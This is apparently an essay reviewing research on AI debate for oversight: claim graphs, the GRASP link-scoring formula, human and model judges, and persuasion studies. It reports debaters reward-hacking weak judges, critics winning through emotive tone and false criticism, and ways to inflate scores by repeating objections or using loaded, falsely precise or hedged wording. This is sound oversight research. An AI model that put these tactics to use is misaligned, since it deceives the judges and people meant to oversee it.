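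A claim graph would remove the bold type and much of the emphasis. It wouldn't stop a critic from misreporting the solution, although a tool like Khan and colleagues' quotation checker could catch invented quotations.

Letting the solver write a rebuttal made the weakened judge's verdicts more reliable, and the solver became almost as accurate as it had been with the normal judge and no rebuttal. The rebuttals helped this judge even though they were full of the same shouting and accusations, presumably because the critic otherwise went unanswered. Preliminary runs with the normal judge showed no benefit from a rebuttal.

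How much the critic's behavior matters depends on what the developer keeps. Kenton and colleagues keep only the solver's first answer and discard the rest of the debate, so they can accept a critic that lies, provided the solver ends up correct. Someone who wants a person to read the debate and reach a verdict has to care whether the critic lies.

In a further experiment, the researchers kept the solver fixed and trained the critic using the true answers. It learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones reasonably well. When they instead rewarded it for getting the judge to reach the right verdict, it improved only slowly. The judge may have been too hard to sway, or its votes too noisy to learn from. Either way, recognizing correct solutions and convincing this judge of the right verdict were separate skills, and a format that made true objections easier to check could help with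 the second.

### Numbered steps did worse than free text

Kenton and colleagues also trained a solver, without a critic, to write in something like nodes. The solver had to write its visible solution as numbered steps, each with a character limit, and it lost reward for breaking the format. They hoped a judge could then check small, easy pieces one after another.

When debaters had to use a structured claim format, accuracy peaked lower than with free text and then fell faster, so the format seems to have made reward hacking worse. This is the most direct evidence that short, separate claims don't protect a judge by themselves.

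It is unclear why this failed. Kenton and colleagues speculate that following the format used up capacity that the model needed for mathematics. That would be a little surprising if this solver could reason privately before writing, as the solvers in the main experiments could, because the format would then have constrained only the write-up. Short steps may also make gaps harder to see. A solver with little room for each step can more easily leave out the justification, and the judge may accept a tidy list without asking what is missing. The researchers didn't study these transcripts closely, so there is little evidence for either explanation.

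The experiment also left out most of what a claim graph is supposed to add. No opponent attacked individual steps, no edges showed which steps depended on which, and the judge still gave one verdict on the whole solution. A fairer conclusion is that splitting text into steps isn't enough when the judge hears only from the author.

In another single-player experiment, the researchers showed the judge two solutions to the same problem and asked it to pick the better one. They expected the comparison to make a bad solution easier to spot, but the solver learned to hack the judge faster than before. The judge was choosing on grounds other than correctness, and the comparison gave those grounds more influence.

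### A longer limit and a harsher critic

In *Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*, Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026) trained a solver and a critic in much the same way, but with a looser limit of 768 tokens per turn, very roughly 550 words. The debaters were copies of Qwen3-30B, the judge was the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B, and the problems came from the harder levels of a public mathematics dataset.

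The critic learned to attack every solution, right or wrong, in harsh, emotive language. In the version where it spoke twice, it learned to approve the solution first and condemn it in its final turn. The judge increasingly rejected correct answers. With another copy of Qwen3-30B as the judge, the same thing happened more slowly.

The critic was winning through tone, even with a limit on how much it could write. It also had the last word, and the rules didn't penalise false criticisms. A claim graph would remove much of the emotive language and put "The solution is correct" and "The solution is incorrect" side by side under the same debater's name, but the critic would still have an incentive to make false criticisms. Wells and colleagues suggest penalising the critic when the solver can show that a criticism is spurious, or having both sides give their final statements at the same time.

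The two studies differ in too many ways besides word count to show that 150 words is safe and 550 isn't. Kenton and colleagues used stronger models and harder problems, and they attribute Wells and colleagues' trouble partly to using problems that the starting model could already solve. Wells and colleagues also present results from only one random seed.

The solver's accuracy rose throughout, even as the judge got worse. With the Llama judge, it ended up between the accuracy of a solver trained without a critic and that of one trained on the true answers. This looks paradoxical, but the training method offers a possible explanation. The solver attempts each problem eight times, and the algorithm compares each attempt's reward with the average of the eight. Suppose attempt *i* earns *q*ᵢ for its quality and loses the same amount *s* to the critic's tone every time. Then

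reward − average reward = (*q*ᵢ − *s*) − (average *q* − *s*) = *q*ᵢ − average *q*.

A critic that is equally nasty about every attempt makes the judge's verdicts worse without necessarily teaching the solver anything false, because the tone cancels out. It doesn't cancel out if the critic's style works better against some attempts than others. If the critic wins every time, all eight rewards are the same and the solver learns nothing.

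A claim graph could make a judge's verdicts much more accurate but do little for the solver being trained. Kenton and colleagues' results with numbered steps suggest it could also do the opposite. Researchers who test a claim graph should therefore measure both the judge's accuracy and the effect on the solver.

### What a direct test would take

Several studies have done part of the necessary experiment. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* shows that judges respond to both the fluency and the factual accuracy of the reasoning attached to an answer. Weak judges often accepted wrong answers that came with fluent reasoning, and strong judges sometimes did too. The study separates style from content but doesn't compare prose with a claim graph.

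Studies that use graphs tend to hold style constant. Misra and colleagues designed their debates to exclude rhetorical variation, and *Can LLMs Judge Debates?* didn't vary the wording either. Guan and Hou, in *When Debate Fails*, trained models on prover-estimator debate, the protocol built on subclaims, but they were studying its incentives.

The research on argument maps cited earlier doesn't show whether a persuasive but wrong side wins fewer votes when the judge reads a finished map, because it measured what students gained from building maps. Better recall of the argument wouldn't answer that question, since people can also remember a misleading case well.

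To test this directly, researchers could take debates with known answers and write a plain and a persuasive version of each side, with the same facts and reasons in both. Some judges would read the prose and others a claim graph made from it. The researchers could measure the effect of style in each format as Liu and colleagues did, by halving the gap in vote share, and then compare the style effects and judge accuracy between formats.

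Such a test would need more people than Liu and colleagues' 369. If each person judges one debate, votes split about evenly, and *n* people read each of the four combinations of format and persuasive side, the standard error of the difference between the two style effects is about 0.5/√*n*. For an 80% chance of detecting that a graph eliminates an 8.6-point effect, *n* has to be about 265, or 1,060 people in all. Detecting that a graph halves the effect would take about 4,200 people.

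A third format, in which someone turns the finished graph back into plain prose, would also help. If judges did equally badly with the graph and with this prose, the conversion to a graph probably lost something they needed. If they did better with the graph, the layout itself was helping.

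## Scoring claims one link at a time

A judge who reads a finished claim graph can still go with an overall impression. The strictest version of the format has the judge score one link at a time and has an algorithm compute the result. Misra and colleagues tested their algorithm, GRASP, with six judge models. The models agreed with each other far more than when they ranked whole debates, but the experiment can't show that they were right more often.

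### The formula and a small example

GRASP starts from an attack matrix *W*, a table with a row and a column for every claim. The entry *W*ᵢⱼ is the judge's score, from 0 to 1, for how strongly claim *i* attacks claim *j*.

The formula also needs to know which claims defend which, but nobody asks the judge about that. The default version multiplies the attack matrix by itself, *D* = *W*², so that

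*D*ₖⱼ = Σᵢ *W*ₖᵢ *W*ᵢⱼ.

Claim *k* defends claim *j* to the extent that *k* attacks something that attacks *j*. The score of each claim is then

*s*ⱼ = (1 + β Σₖ *D*ₖⱼ *s*ₖ) / (1 + α Σᵢ *W*ᵢⱼ *s*ᵢ).

Attacks increase the denominator and defences increase the numerator, while α and β set how much each counts. An attacking claim with a low score lowers its target's score less. A claim that nothing attacks scores 1.

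In the vacation debate, Bob claims that Bali is the better destination, and Alice objects that the passport won't arrive. This example uses α = 1 and β = 0.6, as in the main experiment, and gives every attack a strength of 0.8. Nothing attacks Alice's objection, so it scores 1, and Bob's claim drops to 1/(1 + 0.8) = 0.56.

Bob then replies that expedited service will deliver the passport. Alice's objection drops to 0.56, and Bob's reply defends Bali with strength 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. Bali's new score is

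(1 + 0.6 × 0.64) / (1 + 0.8 × 0.556) = 1.384 / 1.444 = 0.96.

The last column below adds Alice's final reply, that the passport office has suspended expedited service.

| Claim | After Alice's objection | After Bob's reply | After Alice's final reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bali is the better destination. | 0.56 | 0.96 | 0.69 |
| The passport will not arrive in time. | 1.00 | 0.56 | 0.96 |
| Expedited service will deliver it. | | 1.00 | 0.56 |
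| The office has suspended that service. | | | 1.00 |

Bob's reply raises Bali's score both by weakening Alice's objection and through the defence term. Weakening the objection alone would raise the score to only 0.69. If both attacks had full strength (1.0 instead of 0.8), Bali would score 1.07, higher than if Alice had never objected. A debater could therefore gain by raising an objection to its own claim and rebutting it, provided the judge scored both the objection and the answer as strong.

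Support edges don't affect scores in this default version. Bob's point that Bali is warmer than Alaska would add nothing to Bali's score, because it doesn't attack an objection. The formula allows other definitions of defence, but the main experiment used only attacks.

In larger debates, claims can attack each other in circles, so the algorithm has to find the scores by repetition. Every score starts at 1. In each round, the algorithm moves each score 90% of the way to the value the formula gives, a precaution called damping. After Bob's reply, Bali's score would go from 1.00 to 0.79, 0.92, 0.95 and then 0.96.

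Misra and colleagues prove that the scores settle on a single answer if α and β are small enough. The proof requires α to be at most 1 divided by four times the largest total attack on any claim. That limit is 0.31 in the vacation example, well below the value of 1 used here and in the experiment. The proof therefore doesn't cover these settings, and Misra and colleagues note in their appendix that damping can't guarantee a single answer either. This may not matter much in practice. The example settles because it has no circles, and the scores also settled on every small artificial graph used to test the formula.

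### Six judges and 7,000 arguments

In the main experiment, five language models wrote 7,000 arguments about 50 policy proposals, such as abolishing the minimum wage. Some debates were pools of 40 arguments written independently. Others had ten turns, in which a model argued both sides and produced 20 arguments. Six other models served as judges.

Each judge ranked the arguments holistically and also scored how strongly each argument attacked every other one. GRASP used these attack scores to compute a second ranking for each judge. Misra and colleagues then compared the judges' rankings using Kendall's tau, the share of argument pairs that two judges put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Identical rankings score 1 and unrelated ones score about 0.

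| Method | Tau, pools | Tau, ten-turn debates |
|---|---|---|
| Judge ranks the whole debate | 0.34 | 0.31 |
| Judge ranks the whole debate after reading GRASP's criterion | 0.39 | 0.06 |
| Judge scores pairs and GRASP computes the ranking | 0.62 | 0.63 |

Two judges disagreed on the order of about a third of all pairs when they ranked debates directly, and about a fifth with GRASP. Agreement on the best arguments improved less. The overlap between two judges' top three rose from 39% to 51% in the pools and from 41% to 49% in the ten-turn debates.

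The middle row tests whether the judges had simply understood "strong argument" differently. Their instructions were to ignore truth, style and persuasiveness and to rank each argument by how well it withstood the attacks in the debate. Agreement rose slightly in the pools but fell sharply in the ten-turn debates. Two more detailed versions of the ordinary ranking prompt also lowered overall agreement.

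One likely reason is that a model has to keep track of hundreds of relations while it reads to apply the criterion. *Can LLMs Judge Debates?* found that models do this poorly without help. Four models from 2024 ranked arguments from the text of a debate, and the researchers compared their rankings with those of a different formula that had access to the support and attack links. On short debates from an online encyclopedia of arguments, tau averaged 0.09 with plain instructions. It rose to 0.42 when the prompt included three worked examples and an instruction to list the links before ranking. Shuffling the arguments without changing any links lowered the score of Llama 3 70B, the only model tested this way, from 0.40 to 0.30.

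So a model that reads a debate judges it differently from a formula applied to the debate's graph. The model's judgment isn't necessarily worse, because the formula gave every argument the same initial strength, and a reader who noticed that one argument was silly would have had good reason to disagree with the formula.

### Where the agreement came from

In the paper's own diagnostics, adding up the attacks on each argument appears to account for nearly all the improvement, and GRASP's handling of defence for little of it. GRASP's rankings nearly matched the order from least to most attacked, with a correlation of about −0.96 between an argument's rank and the total attack on it. A variant that first rescaled the attack scores matched that order almost perfectly, and judges still agreed at 0.60 in the pools and 0.61 in the ten-turn debates.

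The defence term made more difference in the artificial graphs, where the researchers had worked out rules in advance for which claims should outrank which. GRASP broke 0.3% of these rules, compared with 7.1% when they turned the term off. But the rules came from the same definition of strength as the formula, so the test shows that the formula works as intended, but not that the researchers chose the right definition.

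Averaging may also explain some of the agreement. An argument's total combines 19 or 39 separate scores, so individual errors partly cancel. Across the 300 debates, each judge made about 173,000 pairwise judgments, compared with 300 rankings in the holistic condition. Misra and colleagues didn't check how well the judges would have agreed if each had ranked every debate many times and averaged the results. That comparison would show how much of the gain comes from judging locally rather than from making more judgments.

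Removing style probably explains little of it. The arguments were plain by design and the judges still disagreed about a third of the pairs, so something other than eloquence must have caused most of that disagreement.

The pairwise scores themselves are reasonable but noisy. As a check, the researchers took 152 points from a debating website, each with a counterpoint that a person had written in reply. The judges gave these counterpoints an average attack score of 0.76, compared with 0.38 for other arguments on the same page. But the intended counterpoint was the single strongest attacker for only 23% of the points. (Some of the other arguments may have been good objections too.)

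In one ten-turn debate, some judges scored at least 95% of all ordered pairs of arguments above zero. Each side had ten arguments, so only 53% of the pairs were between opponents. These judges therefore treated many arguments from the same side as at least weak attacks on each other.

### Agreement without accuracy

None of this shows that GRASP would raise judge accuracy in AI debate, because proposals such as abolishing the minimum wage don't have a known right answer. The case for using GRASP to find the truth depends on assuming that six models are more likely to be right when they agree.

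That assumption is weaker than it sounds if the models make the same mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how often judge models were wrong about the same items in sets of paired answers where the better answer was known. If *n* judges have an average correlation ρ between their errors, they carry about as much statistical information as

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

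independent judges. Ten judges based on smaller open models had a correlation of 0.21 and were worth about 3.5 independent ones. Three leading models from different companies had a correlation of 0.56 and were worth about 1.4. Each of the three was right more than 90% of the time, so their shared verdict was usually correct, but the second and third judges added little to the first.

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that automated judges agreed with each other more than with human labels. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), judges marked wrong answers as correct when they had made the same mistake. If six judges share a false belief, they may all score a correct objection to it as weak. GRASP would then turn their shared error into a very consistent ranking.

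The second argument for GRASP is that its scores don't reflect what makes people vote for a debater. Misra and colleagues tested this on 6,967 debates from an online debating site where the audience had voted on which side was more convincing. They added up the scores of each side's arguments and predicted that the side with the higher total would win. The prediction was right in 49.3% of the 5,717 debates set aside for testing. The correlation between the difference in scores and the vote margin was −0.009.

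They take the near-zero correlation as evidence that GRASP measures something distinct from convincingness, and they may be right. But random numbers would also have a near-zero correlation with convincingness, and they wouldn't correlate with truth either. To support using GRASP in AI debate, a study would have to show that its scores follow truth when truth and persuasiveness diverge. This dataset can't show that because it has no labels for truth.

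The test may also have used poor graphs. The attack scores came from RoBERTa-large-MNLI, an older and much smaller model trained to detect contradictions, not from the six judges in the main experiment. If it missed most of the real attacks in long, informal posts, no formula could have recovered them. Either bad edges or a score unrelated to persuasion could therefore explain a null result.

### Whether structure itself persuades

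If the shape of an argument persuades people, a claim graph would preserve some persuasive effect that doesn't depend on wording. Two studies that predict audience reactions from argument structure suggest this is possible, but neither isolates the effect of shape.

In *Exploring the Role of Argument Structure in Online Debate Persuasion*, Li, Durmus and Cardie (2020) used the same collection of online debates as the GRASP test but selected debates by different rules. They classified each sentence as a fact, a value judgment, a policy, a personal testimony or a reference, and recorded which sentences supported which. A simple model using only these features picked the more convincing side 69.5% of the time, compared with 62.6% for always guessing the more common outcome.

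Some kinds of structure predict votes, although the types of claims and their order mattered most. Removing those features from the best model lowered its accuracy by 1.1 points, compared with 0.4 for removing the support links. The more convincing debaters also used more personal testimony, which would remain after conversion to a graph because it is a choice of material.

Pireaud, David and colleagues (2026), in *Learnable Multi-Attribute Gradual Semantics for Predicting Persuasion in Argumentative Debates*, used a method closer to GRASP's. They converted 600 debates, in which people argued with each other or with GPT-4, into graphs averaging 27 nodes and 26 links. A formula passed strength along the links to predict each participant's opinion after the debate. Unlike GRASP, the formula had adjustable weights, which the researchers trained on real changes of opinion.

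The best of hundreds of configurations correctly predicted, in 72.2% of test debates, whether participants moved between opposing, neutral and supporting positions. Always predicting no change, the more common outcome, would have scored 61.1%. With only 90 test debates, that difference amounts to ten debates and is not quite statistically significant (p = 0.064). When the researchers retrained the best configuration from ten random starting points, it averaged 65%.

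The graphs also contained more than structure. Each node had ratings for qualities such as clarity and emotional appeal, each link had its own ratings, and the formula started from the participant's opinion before the debate. Pireaud and colleagues didn't test the links without any of these ratings. Their results are consistent with structure having some persuasive effect, but the ratings could equally explain the results, and several of them describe the kind of rhetoric that a claim graph is supposed to remove.

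Even if structure does have a real effect, that isn't necessarily a flaw. An audience that changes its mind because one side answered every objection is responding to something a judge should care about. But a debater could learn to make a weak case look well defended, and a formula that scores only the links would give it the same score as a case that really was.

### Claims that nobody answers

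In her final reply, for example, Alice says the office has suspended expedited service, but offers no evidence. Her claim scores 1.00, the highest score in the debate, and lowers Bali's score from 0.96 to 0.69. It scores well because Bob hasn't attacked it, perhaps because he doesn't know whether it is true.

GRASP treats a claim without attackers as sufficient by default, which Misra and colleagues list among their basic principles. In AI debate, catching a false claim then depends on the opponent's ability to find and state its flaw. The opponent can't do this in Barnes and Christiano's obfuscated arguments, so the false claims in them would keep their high scores.

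The same rule also favors claims that aren't worth attacking. In a pool of 40 arguments about giving young people's votes extra weight, one said that blockchain voting platforms could handle the different weights securely. GRASP ranked it between first and third for all six judges, but the judges placed it between 17th and 39th when they ranked the arguments directly. GRASP probably ranked it high because it concerns a technical side issue, so the other arguments barely conflicted with it, and its average attack score was only 0.17. Misra and colleagues instead argue that GRASP identified an important argument that holistic judging had undervalued. But the formula doesn't measure relevance, and the judges who put the argument near the bottom may have been right.

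The scoring instructions reserve the top attack score for an argument that "directly contradicts or strongly refutes" another, so a flat denial, even a false one, can score as high as a disproof. The judge still reads both nodes, so their wording can influence the score.

Scoring one claim at a time can also miss what a debater leaves out. Zhang (2026), in *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, gave judges a correct reference answer and compared two prompts, one to split a candidate answer into claims and check each one, and the other to assess the whole answer.

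On questions about common misconceptions, checking claims one at a time was as good as holistic judging or slightly better, by 0.5 to 3.3 points. On questions that needed several answers, it was 7 to 16 points worse. Incomplete answers to these questions gave only half of what the reference contained, but every claim in them could be true. When checking claim by claim, GPT-4.1 marked only 16% of them as incomplete.

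Part of that gap may come from the prompts, since only the holistic one mentioned completeness. But splitting up the reference answer and checking whether the candidate covered each part beat holistic judging by 12 to 21 points. A judge in AI debate has no reference answer, so the opponent would have to supply the missing points as nodes, as Ought's film-review experiment also suggested.

### Giving the judge's opinion back

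An obvious fix is to stop treating all unattacked claims as equally good. The judge could give each claim an initial plausibility score, and the formula could adjust it for attacks and support. Han, Xiong and Ma (2026) tried this in *Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making*, using 2,186 yes-or-no questions about real debates, including court cases, formal debates and Wikipedia discussions about deleting articles. A language model wrote arguments from each speaker's perspective, then scored the arguments and the links between them. The researchers then compared several ways of reaching a verdict.

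| Basis for the verdict | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| A model reads the generated arguments as text | 73.9% |
| A model reads the arguments, links, scores and an initial verdict | 75.1% |
| A formula combines the scores, starting from a neutral position | 74.8% |
| A formula combines the scores, starting from the initial verdict | 78.4% |
| The initial verdict alone | 77.0% |

This is the closest available comparison between holistic judging and a computed result. With the links, scores and initial verdict all available, the formula beat the model by more than three points. This result supports leaving the final step to an algorithm.

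But the initial verdict was itself holistic, because it came from a separate model that had read the original debate and estimated the probability of each outcome. The formula scored about two points below that model without the initial verdict, and only 1.4 points above it when the verdict was included. Most of that gain came from debates where the initial verdict was uncertain. When the model had been at least 80% confident, the formula corrected 25 errors and introduced 33 new ones. Another method in the comparison, which built its own tree of arguments and started from a neutral position, scored only about 65%.

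The best result therefore depended on bringing back the overall impression that local judgment was meant to exclude, along with any influence style had on it. That influence may even have helped here, because most of the questions asked who won the debate or changed someone's mind, and a speaker's style can affect both. It wouldn't necessarily help a judge trying to work out which side is telling the truth.

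## What still persuades inside a claim graph

Even when a judge scores one link at a time, the debaters still choose how to word each node and how many nodes to write. The wording of a single claim influences judges, though usually by a few percentage points and not always in favour of the more confident version. The number of claims is probably the bigger weakness, because a claim graph consists almost entirely of factual claims, and AI systems persuade people more when they make more of them.

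### One node, three wordings

Suppose Bob's only evidence about the passport is a notice on the passport office's website that expedited applications usually take about two weeks. He could turn the notice into a node in several ways.

| Wording | Node |
|---|---|
| Neutral | Expedited service usually takes about two weeks. |
| Loaded | The passport office's reliable expedited service takes just two weeks. |
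| Falsely precise | Expedited service takes 13.8 days on average. |

Each version is one sentence of at most ten words, so a word cap would allow all of them. In the loaded version, "just" is framing, which presents the same fact so that it looks better or worse. "Reliable" is a presupposition, something the sentence assumes without asserting. If Alice replies that the service really takes four weeks, she disputes the number but doesn't challenge the reliability. Bob has also dropped "usually", which makes a typical waiting time sound more like a promise.

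The falsely precise version has no emotive words for a filter to catch. But 13.8 looks like a measurement, and Bob has measured nothing.

He could also add a certainty marker such as "certainly", swap "two weeks" for "a fourteen-day adjudication window", or write that travel experts agree with him. Appeals to authority are the hardest of these to regulate. A named source that the judge can look up is evidence, so banning citations would remove content. "Experts agree" gives the judge nothing to check, yet *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024) lists authoritative references among the things that may sway model judges.

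Presuppositions can mislead a judge who otherwise reasons well. *FramingQA* (2026), a set of test questions about law, medicine, finance and robotics, builds a correct or incorrect assumption into each question. It attributes the errors to models reasoning from the false assumption rather than giving in to social pressure from the user. A judge who had accepted that the passport service was reliable could similarly score every later link sensibly and still pick the wrong answer.

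### How people respond to a reworded claim

In *Stability Regimes for Framing-Sensitive Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, De Lima, Liu and Yang (2026) used a language model to restate short factual claims in five ways. The model could present "Stevie Ray Vaughan was born in Dallas, Texas" as widely acknowledged, or attribute it to an unnamed authority. Other versions used emotional or sensational language, or associated the claim with high status. Participants then made 2,400 judgments about whether claims were true, without looking anything up. Half of the judgments were about false claims.

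The wording affected how often participants accepted false claims (p = 0.038) but did not reliably affect how often they accepted true ones (p = 0.23). De Lima and colleagues conclude that framing primarily affects false claims. If so, framing directly reduces the truth advantage, and removing framing from a debate would be worth a fair amount of effort.

The evidence for that asymmetry is weak, though. Converted to Cramér's V, an effect size from 0 to 1, the results are 0.10 for false claims and 0.08 for true ones, so framing may have mattered almost as much for the true claims.

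Knowing the topic didn't protect participants from accepting false claims. Those who knew little about it accepted about half of them, whatever the wording. Those who knew it well accepted significantly more than half in the emotional and prestige versions, but they also accepted 66% in the plain version. Much of the error therefore didn't depend on framing.

People's tendency to trust confident wording may matter less when they can check the answer. In *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024), human annotators compared short answers with a reference answer. Their accuracy barely changed when an answer began with "I am confident that" or "I'm not sure, but". It was 87.3% with no such markers, 87.3% with confident ones and 87.0% with doubtful ones. The test covered only 100 answers, but it suggests that judges with reliable evidence in front of them can ignore tone, which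 is another reason to attach evidence to the nodes.

### Why hedging helps in one test and hurts in another

Model judges in the same experiment were much worse at ignoring doubt, even though they too had the reference answers. GPT-4o accepted 92.7% of one system's correct answers in neutral wording and 91.2% with confident markers, but only 73.7% with doubtful ones. Llama-3-8B fell from 95.0% to 47.8% when the answers expressed doubt. GPT-4-Turbo hardly changed, so the effect varied a lot even among models of a similar age. All of these models are now old. When GPT-4o chose between a correct and an incorrect answer, a task closer to debate, adding doubt to the correct answer lowered its accuracy by only 5 points.

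A more recent experiment found that hedging helped. Wu, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?*, had 11 open models judge single claims from scientific papers, each paired with a table or figure. Every claim appeared once with evidence that supported it and once with an altered version that refuted it. Another model reworded the claims, and the researchers counted how many times out of ten each judge called a claim supported. The table gives the range of changes in that rate across the 11 models, in percentage points.

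| Change to the claim | When the evidence supported it | When the evidence refuted it |
|---|---|---|
| Rewritten in a cautious tone | +1.8 to +6.2 | +2.4 to +9.0 |
| One hedging word added | +0.4 to +2.5 | +1.4 to +3.7 |
| Rewritten to impress reviewers | −6.5 to −0.4 | −2.4 to +1.0 |

Cautious wording made every model more likely to accept claims, including refuted ones. Wording meant to impress reviewers made all of them somewhat less likely to accept supported claims. A debater would therefore persuade these judges more effectively by sounding modest.

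The two experiments conflict less than they seem. "Roughly 13% of participants were smokers" is a weaker claim than "13% of participants were smokers", so more evidence fits it and a judge should find it easier to accept. Adding "I'm not sure, but" leaves the claim unchanged, and a judge may read it as a refusal to commit. This difference between hedges can't be the whole explanation, because the effect persisted when Wu and colleagues excluded rewrites with hedges before numbers or comparisons. Still, a format that treated all hedges alike would probably get some wrong.

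Accuracy barely changed for most of the 11 models because they were usually close to certain, so a shift of a few points rarely moved their scores past 50%. A claim graph could remove that protection if its formula uses the judge's score for each link instead of a yes-or-no verdict, because even a rise from 0.50 to 0.55 would then directly affect the result.

Weak models may have more trouble with emotive wording than with hedging. De Lima and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama to check claims, and it got 38% of the plainly worded ones wrong and 47% of the sensational ones. These errors include both rejecting true claims and accepting false ones, so the gap doesn't measure how much a debater could gain from sensational wording.

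Asking the judge differently can help, depending on how. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) describes making one of several competing answers more assertive, which shifted model judges' outcomes by 4 to 11 points with ordinary prompting. The most resistant prompting method reduced this to between 0 and 2 points, while another increased it to between 8 and 14. Merely shortening or simplifying the instructions doesn't seem to be enough. *Style over Substance?* (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6 review scientific papers rewritten to sound more or less confident, and the large difference in its reviews remained under three neutral variations of the prompt. (A whole paper also gives a writer far more opportunities to sound confident than a node does.)

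### More claims, more persuasion

Stripping out confident language would leave in place the facts and evidence that seem to make current AI systems most persuasive. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 19 language models try to change the political opinions of almost 77,000 people in the UK. They gave the models different strategies, including storytelling and appeals to moral values. Telling a model to provide facts and evidence worked best, shifting opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the model was simply told to be persuasive.

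Across the strategies, each additional fact-checkable claim was associated with 0.30 more points of persuasion. The number of claims explained an estimated 44% of the variation in persuasive effect across all experimental conditions.

More persuasive systems were also less accurate. The most persuasive combinations of model, prompt and training made 22.1 claims per conversation, 29.7% of them inaccurate, compared with study averages of 5.6 claims and 16.0%. That is between six and seven inaccurate claims per conversation instead of about one. The inaccuracy looks like a by-product, because telling a model to make things up didn't make it more persuasive. But an opponent in a debate would still have to answer those claims.

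The group then compared AI systems with ordinary people, professional canvassers and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations. The debaters chose the issues and prepared for about eight hours, but AI still changed people's attitudes by 4.6 points more.

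The AI's replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers made the AI write at roughly the debaters' length and speed, its fact-checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12, and its 4.1-point lead over debaters with extra coaching disappeared. People's ratings of its arguments and of how much they had learned fell about twice as much as their ratings of how enjoyable it was to talk to.

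Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, while the number of accurate claims explained 75%. Hedges and emphatic words didn't account for AI's persuasive advantage over people. AI used fewer of both, and adjusting for them left the advantage intact.

The evidence that claim quantity drives persuasion is not conclusive, because the restriction changed length and speed as well as the number of claims. Coaching also raised the debaters' own count by 1.6 claims, or 54%, which implies they made four or five per conversation after coaching. The restricted AI made more than twice as many and was no more persuasive, so something about the debaters' claims, or how they presented them, must have compensated for the smaller number.

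These were also mostly conversations about political opinions, with no opponent and often no right answer.

### Why a claim graph may leave this open

A word cap on each node doesn't limit the number of nodes, so a debater could still add reasons, as in the longer speeches that Liu and colleagues tested. The format also removes the greetings, anecdotes and transitions that take up space in prose, so a debater could fit more claims into the same number of words.

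How much this matters depends on why more claims persuade, and Hackenburg and colleagues couldn't distinguish between several explanations. People may treat a large number of arguments as a sign of a strong case. If so, a diagram with fifteen boxes on one side and six on the other would make the imbalance obvious. Alternatively, a longer list may be more likely to include the one point that matters to a particular reader. Removing duplicates would then do little, because the extra points that persuade aren't duplicates. Or each claim may add a bit of weight, as true and relevant evidence should.

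An opponent who can answer is a safeguard that these conversations lacked, and the 2026 experiments suggest it is needed. How strongly people felt that a persuader had lied or made things up was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with the share of its claims that were inaccurate.

A debater can also mislead by selecting true claims. Bob could write six accurate nodes about Bali's temperature, beaches and prices and leave out the rainy season. In *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, Jones and Bergen (2024) distinguish rational persuasion, which relies on open argument, from manipulation, which works covertly, but they note that the line may be unclear when someone uses facts selectively. Rules about wording can't help here because the wording is fine, so Alice has to correct the omission.

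### Wording and number in the scoring formula

Both channels also affect scores in GRASP, the link-scoring formula. With the settings used earlier, a claim that faces only unanswered attacks scores 1/(1 + w), where w is the total weight of those attacks. Suppose Alice attacks Bob's claim that Bali is the better destination, and Bob hasn't replied.

| Alice's attack | Calculation | Score of Bob's claim |
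|---|---|---|
| One node with weight 0.5 | 1 / 1.5 | 0.67 |
| The same node, with loaded wording that lifts its weight to 0.7 | 1 / 1.7 | 0.59 |
| Three paraphrases, each with weight 0.5 | 1 / 2.5 | 0.40 |
| Three loaded paraphrases, each with weight 0.7 | 1 / 3.1 | 0.32 |

The increase from 0.5 to 0.7 is invented and probably too large. A rise of five points, closer to what Wu and colleagues observed with cautious wording, would leave Bob's claim at 0.65. Unlike repetition, wording has a limited effect because a single attack can't weigh more than 1. Even the most persuasive wording could lower the claim only to 0.50, and Alice can get the same result by writing her original objection twice.

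Three independent objections would also give 0.40, and then the low score would be reasonable. The formula cannot distinguish three independent objections from three copies of the same one unless someone merges the copies first.

Repeating an objection does the most damage when the rebuttal is linked to only one copy. Suppose Alice objects to Bob's claim, and Bob's rebuttal attacks her objection with a strength of 0.8. If she made the objection once, his claim recovers to 0.97. If she made it three times, his claim recovers to 0.94 when the judge links the rebuttal to every copy, but only to 0.54 when the judge links it to one. GRASP's pairwise scoring should usually pick up the other links, but a graph in which debaters draw one edge from each node would leave them out.

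Copying the rebuttal helps even more. If Bob writes three versions of it against a single objection, his claim scores 1.50, compared with 1.00 for a claim that nobody attacks. Misra and colleagues warn that errors from biased or noisy scorers may carry over into rankings, but here the total would be wrong even if the judge scored every link correctly.

### Edge labels and layout

Labeling an edge "refutes" makes a stronger claim than labeling it "attacks", so debaters shouldn't choose the labels. A fixed vocabulary prevents them from doing so and has almost no downside.

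The question that the judge answers about each link is harder to get right. "How strongly does the passport delay undermine the trip?" already implies that there is a delay. *JudgeSense* (2026) tested 25 model judges on 880 items and found that even harmless rewording of a request made their verdicts less consistent than repeating it did. Rewording reduced agreement by 0.181 on the most affected task, which used an ordered scale, and by 0.057 on the next most affected. Scoring an attack from 0 to 1 also uses an ordered scale, so it may be similarly sensitive to wording. Developers could ask several versions of the question and average the scores, but this would require more judgments for every link.

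Human judges might also pay more attention to a node at the top of the page or in a larger box. Equal box sizes and shuffled positions would distribute that advantage more evenly, although shuffling could make a long chain of rebuttals harder to follow.

### Rewriting nodes in neutral words

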